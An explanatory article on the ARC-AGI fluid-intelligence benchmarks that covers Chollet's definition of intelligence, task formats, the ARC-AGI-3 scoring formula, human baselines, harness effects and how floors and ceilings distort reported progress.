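# Fluid-intelligence benchmarks in AI timelines forecasts and laboratory claims

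## What these puzzle tests are and what they are meant to measure

Fluid-intelligence benchmarks test how well an AI system solves kinds of problems it has not seen before. Most AI tests rely on knowledge, so a model that has learned enough chemistry will do well on a chemistry exam. Fluid-intelligence tests instead use abstract puzzles without words or subject matter, so the system has to work out the rule on the spot. The best known is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now builds and scores. Companies cite ARC-AGI results when they launch models, and forecasters use them in timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

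The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games that come without instructions. When the test was released in March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September under one of two test setups. By 18 November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

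People drew opposite conclusions from both the low scores and the high ones. According to The Decoder's summary, the test's makers took the March result to show how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. OpenAI later disagreed. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, yet it did badly on these puzzles. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor performance to the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step.

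Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September press briefing with the words quoted in that headline. This time it was a skeptic who pointed to the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, noted that the same model had scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The foundation was also more cautious than Brockman. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but adds that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI".

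Judging between these readings requires knowing what a puzzle score can reveal about the person or AI system that produced it. The idea of using puzzle scores this way comes from testing people.

### Fluid intelligence in people and in machines

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and practiced skill a person already has, such as vocabulary or long division. A child who works out the rules of a new card game by watching two rounds relies mostly on fluid intelligence, while an accountant filling in a familiar form relies mostly on crystallized intelligence.

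A test of fluid intelligence needs problems that nobody has had the chance to learn. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which date from 1938, came close. Each item is a grid of simple figures with one missing. The figures change by some rule along the rows and columns (each step might add a line or rotate a shape by a quarter turn), and the person picks the figure that completes the pattern. Because the items need no reading and hardly any schooling, psychologists came to treat matrix puzzles as a standard measure of fluid intelligence. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on ARC-AGI, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) say the benchmark was modelled partly on Raven's matrices.

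In people, scores on such tests help predict performance elsewhere. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, and he proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained the pattern. Test scores also correlate with outcomes outside testing, such as school results, and psychologists judge a test's validity partly by these correlations.

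A century of data links people's puzzle scores to their other abilities, but that link need not hold for machines. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and would presumably learn other things well too. A chess program does not acquire its skill this way. Intelligence tests have the same weakness when applied to machines. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that could solve geometric analogy questions like those in IQ tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the questions and coded the solution, and in Chollet's view the only intelligence at work in such a case is the programmer's. Using puzzle scores to predict an AI system's other abilities therefore requires fresh evidence. Chollet argues that a test's designers should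 be able to state which broad abilities a good result predicts, and how well, ideally with statistics.

### Chollet's argument: skill can be bought

Chollet's main complaint in 2019 was that AI researchers measured skill and mistook it for intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned little beyond how to make a chess machine. Humans use general abilities such as planning, memory and learning to play chess, but a program can reach the same strength by shortcuts, so building one that plays well doesn't clearly lead to those general abilities.

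A later system, OpenAI Five, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play the game with only 16 of its more than 100 characters.

Chollet argues that a developer can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. He illustrates the second method with a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and answers a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Such a table can hardly generalize, but with unlimited training data it would master any video game.

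Chollet instead emphasizes how far a system can go beyond what it has met, and he distinguishes degrees of this. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalizes locally, within one known task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalize broadly. People generalize further still, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything in their past. Chollet adds that the situation should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers' insight is mistaken for the system's. He calls generalization under this condition developer-aware generalization, and the condition matters a good deal for ARC-AGI.

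He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills across a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

The formal version separates the learner from what it has learned. A task presents situations and scores the responses. The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, produces a "skill program", and the skill program gives the responses. In the training phase the learner gets feedback after each response, updates itself and writes a new skill program. In the evaluation phase the last skill program faces new situations alone. Its results measure skill, while intelligence is a property of the learner that wrote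 it. Without its weights and probabilities, the measure has this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors stand for how much of the solution the system contained at the start, experience for how much relevant information it received in training, and generalization difficulty for how much of the solution the training examples left open. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of the shortest programs that would do the job. No general procedure can compute these lengths, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system, and a benchmark can only approximate it. The designers give every test-taker the same few examples, require only knowledge that everyone can be assumed to have, and make each task new, so that they can interpret any remaining differences in skill as differences in efficiency. If a system has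 practiced on thousands of close imitations of the tasks, these conditions no longer hold, and its score measures skill rather than efficiency.

Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and not everyone accepts it as a full account. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This objection does little to weaken the test, but it matters for how people describe the results, since a system might learn new puzzles efficiently and still lack other things people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

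### The knowledge that the puzzles take for granted

No test can do without prior knowledge altogether, because a learner that assumes nothing about its data cannot learn from them. Chollet took his list of permitted assumptions from a theory in developmental psychology known as core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke helped to develop. On this theory humans are born with four sets of expectations, and share most of them with other animals:

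- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

A puzzle must not depend on any other knowledge, such as language, learned symbols like arrows, concepts like "cat", or games like chess that some people have practiced.

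Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list. He also sets a stricter condition, that systems with more extensive prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. This conflicts with present uses of the test, because a language model trained on a large share of the public internet hardly meets that condition. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's (2026) technical report on the third version, states that no prior knowledge or learned heuristic helps with ARC-AGI-1, which would answer the objection. But it also states that recent models had probably trained on great numbers of similar tasks, which weakens that answer.

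### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same format. Each task has a few pairs of colored grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colors. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives a new input grid and must produce the matching output. Vahdati and colleagues note that the solver gets two attempts and only an exact match counts.

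One task in their survey gives the solver only two example pairs of grids. The inputs show straight red line segments, and the outputs add light-blue diamonds around them. A solver might first notice that the red cells haven't moved and that all the new cells are light blue, and then that the blue on one side of a segment mirrors the blue on the other. The solver must then work out how far the blue should spread, which has to depend on the segment itself because the input offers no other clue. The solver can check this guess against the second pair before drawing the diamonds in the test grid. The puzzle requires an understanding of objects, symmetry and perhaps a little counting, all of which are core knowledge.

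ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. A rule may have several steps, each depending on the result of the one before, or a shape may act as a symbol whose meaning changes with its surroundings. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives average human times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the test-taker all the evidence at the start. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes what they measure as "passive fluid intelligence". In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker has to find the evidence by playing a game. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, press an undo button, and click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting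 with an easy introduction, and no text states the rules or the goal. The designers also ban digits, letters and conventions such as green for "go".

One example is the game code-named tu93, which ARC Prize describes as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols, though a new player does not know even that. The technical report lists four abilities that the games should call on, and tu93 plausibly needs them all. The first is exploration, in which the player presses keys to see which cells respond. The second is modeling, or turning those observations into rules that predict what a wall, a guard or a patrol will do next. The third is goal-setting, because the player must decide what to aim for before any level has ended. The fourth is planning and execution, which involves finding a sequence of moves that gets past the patrols and changing it when a prediction fails. GPT-6 Astra, in a harness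 that let it write and run code, built up its tools for tu93 in a similar way. It started with a maze solver, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and used another script to compare its predictions with the screen.

These four names describe the abilities the designers believe a game demands. The score is a single number based on how many moves a system needs compared with human players. Readers cannot tell from a low score which of the four abilities was missing.

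What a player learns in tu93 would be of little help in s5i5, where on-screen controls lengthen, shorten and rotate colored parts. The foundation's rule of thumb is that two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation has published 25 games and holds back 110. It uses 55 of the withheld games, the semi-private set, to score commercial models, so these games pass through the companies' servers. The other 55 stay fully private for the prize competition.

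### Two definitions of AGI

Whether a score on such games is informative about AGI depends on the definition of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation considers a system to be AGI when it can learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The first definition is about learning and the second is about results, so a system could in principle satisfy one without the other. Suppose a company spent heavily to train a model for one occupation after another until it did most paid work better than people. The model would meet OpenAI's definition, but its skill would be bought, in Chollet's sense, and it might still be slow to learn anything new. A system that learned everything as quickly as a person does would meet the first definition, but it would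 start out as a beginner in most professions.

An ARC-AGI-3 score bears directly on the first definition, because it measures how efficiently a system handles something it hasn't seen before, compared with people who haven't seen it either. But it covers only a small part of "any skill". ARC Prize itself points out that the games have a tightly bounded format, deterministic mechanics (the same move in the same position always has the same effect) and closed-ended goals (there is always a definite way to win).

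The evidence for the second definition is much more indirect, because the games involve no clients, deadlines or half-finished work by somebody else. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) noted in October that the scores left open whether Astra met the economic standard in OpenAI's own definition, and that OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, a test built from tasks in real occupations. Another measure closer to paid work is the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. A puzzle score could still serve as indirect evidence about work if models that did better on the puzzles also did better on long tasks, much as matrix scores and school results correlate in people.

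## How a score is calculated, and what the human baseline means

A score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is the percentage of tasks that a system gets exactly right in at least one of two attempts. Systems get a second attempt partly because some tasks have more than one sensible reading. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, quotes the launch announcement's statement that certain tasks have "explicit ambiguity" and need two guesses.

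Small differences between scores mean little. ARC Prize (2025) put 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, so each task is worth 0.83 percentage points. The foundation runs a model only once at each setting. A model that could solve half of all possible tasks of this kind could easily score four or five points above or below 50%, depending on which 120 tasks the designers chose.

### Test sets and verification

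Developers can study the public tasks and train models on them, so a score on those tasks may reflect practice. ARC-AGI-1 originally had one hidden set, which was reserved for competitions. In 2024, ARC Prize added the semi-private set to test commercial models.

Early results showed why hidden tasks matter. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists the winning program from the 2020 competition at 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks were easier, which could explain some of the drop, but an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43% on the same two sets.

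Even a private test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and returned an estimated 10,000 scores to entrants. Each score gave a small hint about which changes to a program helped on the hidden tasks.

A "verified" score is one that ARC Prize obtained itself, on hidden tasks, through its official process. Under its testing policy, companies must agree not to retain the tasks, and ARC Prize leaves web search off. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, and ARC Prize states in the policy that they get no privileged access to hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes. Even a verified score could come from a model that had practiced on similar puzzles.

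ARC Prize has published conflicting statements about which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report, describes the withheld games as significantly more difficult than the public ones. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 7.8% on what appears to be the semi-private set, which fits the technical report better. Until ARC Prize resolves this, a public score is a poor guide to the verified score.

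### Why ARC Prize reports cost beside accuracy

A system can sometimes solve a puzzle by trying a vast number of candidate rules until one fits the examples. In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all teams' entries combined solved 49%, mostly through this kind of brute-force search. Enough computing power can therefore replace some of the reasoning the test is supposed to measure.

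ARC Prize plots accuracy against cost per task, because accuracy alone does not show how much computing a system used. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task.

The foundation calculates cost from retail prices, so the figure includes the provider's profit margin and falls when the provider cuts its prices. This makes cost a rough measure of effort, and it is even rougher for comparisons with people. For ARC-AGI-2, Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, reported a human cost of $17 per task, most of which presumably paid people for turning up. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize later calculated both testers' pay, which was about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses, and the energy their brains used, which would have cost less than a tenth of a cent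 as electricity.

The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the September results cost more, so the foundation evidently made an exception.

### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of moves a system makes with a human baseline. A move is any input that affects the game. Reasoning and calls to software tools don't count, so the cost of a run is the only published sign of how much reasoning went into it.

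The technical report defines the score in three steps:

1. Level score: S = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²
2. Game score: E = the smaller of (w₁ + … + wₖ) ÷ W and (w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ) ÷ W
3. Total score: T = the average of E over all games

In the first line, *h* is the human baseline for the level, measured in moves, and *a* is the number of moves the AI system made. In the second line, *n* is the number of levels in the game and *k* is the number the system completed. The weight *w* of a level is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. *W* is the sum of all the weights. A level that the system does not complete scores zero.

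Squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The weights reduce the influence of the opening levels, which a player can sometimes pass by luck. The first term in the game score is a ceiling that prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast.

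The printed formula doesn't quite match the text around it. Because the formula squares after applying the cap, the highest possible score for a level would be 1.15², or about 132%. The report's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 115%, which the example below uses.

Suppose a game has six levels, so the weights add up to 21, and a system plays it as follows. The move counts are invented.

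| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 115% (capped) | 4.60 |
| 5 | 45 | 90 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10.02, and dividing by 21 gives a game score of 47.7%. (With the formula as printed, it would be 51.0%.) This is below the ceiling for completing five of the six levels, which is 15 ÷ 21, or 71.4%, so the ceiling has no effect here. The system completed five levels and lost most of its points on the last two, so a score of 48% doesn't mean it failed half the game. If it had also finished level 6 in 50 moves, its score would have risen to 76.3%.

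The cap also lets a system get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. A system could take twice the baseline number of moves on level 1, reach the cap on the other five levels, and still get 100% for the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a score of 100% more strictly, as matching or beating the baseline on every level of every game.

To save money, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, a rule the formula doesn't include. According to the technical report, this barely affects scores, because a slower solution would have earned less than 4% for that level anyway. But a system stopped on level 3, for example, never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight and which it might have played well.

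### How the baseline changed in April

ARC Prize has changed the human baseline in this formula since launch. In March the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two changes on 14 April: the baseline became the median player on each level, and the cap on level scores rose from 100% to 115%. The September post on GPT-6 Astra uses the April baseline, the median among players who completed the level.

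ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest move count out of reach, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player could also easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

The foundation estimated that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point, but it made that estimate when leading models scored below 1% and completed few levels. A system that finishes most levels could gain far more. If the second-best player took 20 moves on a level and the median player took 28, a system that took 28 would score 51% under the old rules and 100% under the new ones. Astra's result probably depends less on the change than this example suggests, because at its highest reasoning setting it used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median player. Still,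 the March and September scores are on different scales.

The "median" human baseline for a level is based only on people who finished it, not those who gave up. ARC Prize takes the third-fastest player when four or five people finish a level, and the same rule picks the slower player when only two finish. For example, only 2 of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 completed its last level, so the slower of those two set the baseline for that level.

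### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize includes a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two testers independently complete all its levels. The human score of 100% means that every game met this requirement, not that any one person solved all the games or that a typical person would.

The testers were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, counts 486 of them, while ARC Prize's posts from April and September give 458 and about 500. The testers came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, and nobody told them the games had anything to do with AI. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee (about $130 in the April post, $115 in the September one) plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one try at a game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30.

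The foundation's table records 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but in 15 of the games fewer than half the players reached the end.

OpenAI used the public game logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the ARC-AGI-3 scale. The company had a reason to prefer a low figure, because it published the estimate beside its own model's 38.3%. But the success rate of 42% makes the estimate plausible, and anyone can check it against the logs.

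People might have done better with a stronger incentive to persist. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, which suggests that many players gave up long before the time limit. Players received a fixed fee for the session and a bonus for each solution, so it made sense to leave a hard game and look for an easier one. The LessWrong post makes the same point about ARC-AGI-2, where the pay was similar.

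For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on a large pool of candidate puzzles, counting any view longer than five seconds as an attempt. Of these attempts, 62% succeeded. For the puzzles in the final benchmark, the success rate was 66%, or 75% when they averaged by task. At launch, Johnivan reported a human average of 60%. These averages include easier training tasks. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart in the paper that the average tester solved at most about 53% of the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

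A hard task can still pass the rule that two people must solve it. If ten people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, it has about a 30% chance of qualifying. More than 300 candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 did not meet this standard, so the pool probably contained many borderline tasks, some of which qualified by chance.

The first human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested 1,729 crowd-workers on the 800 public tasks, paying $10 for a handful of tasks. With three attempts per task, people averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks. With two attempts, as in the AI test, the evaluation average was 60.2%. Yet all but 10 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of people solved every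 task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, argues that the makers of ARC-AGI-3 "cook their metrics to guarantee high human scores". This is fair as a criticism of the 100%, which follows from how they chose the games. It does not explain away the low AI scores of March, however. Leading models were then below 1%, far short of even the average tester's 48%.

### Which human is "human level"?

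The human figures come from different kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: somebody solved it | 98.8% (at least one person, public evaluation tasks) | 100% (at least two people) | 100% (at least two people) |
| Average tester | 60.2% (two attempts, public evaluation tasks) | about 53% or lower (semi-private tasks) | 48% (OpenAI's estimate, public games) |
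| Median player who finished each level | not used | not used | 100% by definition |

The panel is the hardest standard on the grid puzzles because it credits humans with every task that any two testers could solve, while an AI system has to solve all of them alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, roughly matching the average tester but reaching only about half the panel's score. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, well above the average tester but still below the panel.

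GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. This is well below the median finisher but above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate comes from the public games and Astra's score from the semi-private ones. With the Provider Adapter, Astra reached the median finisher's level, and at its highest reasoning setting it used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. It is harder to tell whether Astra also plays better than the best humans, because the total score is capped at 100% however few moves a system uses.

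## How quickly each version was solved, and how floors and ceilings distort the trend

AI systems took about five years to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Part of this apparent rapid acceleration comes from how the foundation builds each version and how scores change near 0% and 100%.

The table below lists milestone scores for commercial models. The ARC-AGI-1 figures up to 2024 come from Chollet's statement announcing the o3 result, quoted in Willison (2024). Most of the figures since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

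| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | April 2026 | leading commercial model | 85% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
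| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.26% |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard harness), 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (Standard harness), 100% (Provider Adapter) |

A chart that mixes different kinds of ARC-AGI-2 results can show a jump where only the kind of result has changed. In December 2025 the best score was 24%, 37.6%, 54% or 75%, depending on which results were counted. ARC Prize (2025) reported the first three. The 24% came from the winner of its offline competition and the 37.6% from Claude Opus 4.5. The 54% came from the startup Poetiq, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro with software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. Without that software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. *The ARC benchmark's fall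 marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2 later that month, but on the public tasks.

### Months from launch to 85%

ARC Prize set 85% as the target for its ARC-AGI-2 contest (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026), so 85% is a convenient threshold for calling a version solved. The launch dates for the second and third versions come from ARC Prize's list of its posts.

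| Version | Launch | First score of 85% or more | Months | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | 61 | o3 preview, with 172 times the computing of its 75.7% run |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | April 2026 | 13 | commercial model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 | Provider Adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | not by early December | more than 8 | Standard harness |

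The 61 months for ARC-AGI-1 include a long period when the test attracted much less effort than later. The foundation announced its first million-dollar competition in June 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that by the end of that year at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and several large companies had started internal projects. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% six months after the announcement. If ARC-AGI-1 is timed from the announcement, the three versions took 6, 13 and 5 months, and the acceleration disappears. That starting date is debatable too, since the models of 2019 would probably have failed even with a prize on offer.

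How quickly ARC-AGI-3 was solved depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% with the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, no model had passed 85% by early December. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom harness with which models reached 99% on the public games in July, four months after launch.

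The standard for solving the benchmark also changed. On ARC-AGI-3, a system could finish every level of every game and still score below 85% if it used too many moves.

### Why launch scores are low

ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for humans and hard for AI. In its 2025 review, the foundation described this as a loop in which, as AI improves, it looks for a new kind of task that ordinary people can do and current models can't. Chollet's proposed sign of AGI is that nobody can find such tasks any more.

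A low score at launch is therefore partly a result of the test's design. Suppose there were ten kinds of puzzle that people found easy, and the best models could solve eight of them. A designer following this rule would build the new test from the other two, and the models would score close to zero. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that the models lacked fluid intelligence, although they could solve eight of the ten kinds.

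When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated, yet every leading model scored below 1% on the third. Scores fell because the foundation had moved to a format that tested a weakness the older versions did not reach, not because the models had become worse.

A low launch score still shows that such a weakness exists, and in March 2026 it was large. But the score can't show how many other weaknesses there are or how long this one will last. If most of the tasks depend on the same missing ability, a model that acquires it may go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all.

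### Progress that scores near zero don't show

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the ARC-AGI-1 score rose by only five points in four years, while language models went from writing passable paragraphs to writing working software. Chollet interpreted the nearly flat scores as evidence that these models could not adapt to new tasks, and he called o3's result a "step-function increase". Another possibility is that the models were getting closer to solving the puzzles all along. Only an exact match counts, so a model that works out most of a rule gets the same zero as a model that works out none of it, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

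The ARC-AGI-3 games offer better evidence, because the foundation records every move. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, the foundation went through 160 replays and reasoning records. Coding agents compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, but the replays show a fair amount of partial understanding:

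- In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move how to rotate a container, and by its sixth it had seen paint pour out. It never worked out that it should combine the two to copy a target picture, and it scored 0%.
- In ar25, Opus understood by its fourth move that the pieces moved in mirror image. It finished the first level and eventually found the new mechanism in the second, but then drifted into rules that didn't exist. Its score for the game was 0.15%.
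- In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but did not commit to a plan based on them.

ARC Prize concluded that the two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including the right one, but failed to choose between them. A developer would want to know this, but couldn't infer it from the scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

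The scoring formula makes the floor lower still. Take a game with six levels and a system that matches the human baseline on every level it finishes. Later levels carry more weight, so its score rises like this:

| Levels finished | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the game | 4.8% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 47.6% | 71.4% | 100% |

If a model improved by one level every month, its score would rise by about 5 points in the first month and 29 in the last. The chart would seem to show acceleration even though the model was improving at a constant rate. Wasted moves strengthen the effect. A system that finishes three of the six levels with twice the baseline number of moves scores 7.1%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July.

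Small chance differences also matter when scores are near zero. In a six-level game, playing the first level perfectly adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total score across 55 games. GPT-5.5's 0.43% is worth about five such levels and Opus 4.7's 0.18% about two, so luck on a few first levels could have reversed their order.

### Differences that scores near the maximum don't show

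Ten models on ARC Prize's list have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, so the test can no longer separate them. Claude Fable 5 reached that score in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored no higher in November. Perhaps all ten fail the same one or two tasks, either because the tasks are too hard or because they have more than one defensible answer.

ARC-AGI-2 is nearly at the same point. The difference between GPT-6's 95.0% and GPT-6.2's 95.8% is a single task.

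On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, but they were 7.6 points apart with the Standard harness. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter scores might conclude that the newer model had hardly improved at these games. The ceiling also hides the effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, and the highest setting did not produce the best result. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

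Saturation affects only the strongest models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, a smaller model, scores 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, well within the useful range of both tests.

The choice of test can therefore decide whether two models look alike. In the autumn of 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked nearly equal on the grid puzzles: both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. The list doesn't give the harness for either ARC-AGI-3 score, so the setup may account for some of the gap.

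### The same scores on a logit scale

Statisticians often deal with floors and ceilings by converting a proportion *p* into its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower scores have negative logits. The scale stretches out towards both ends, so going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 98% to 99%.

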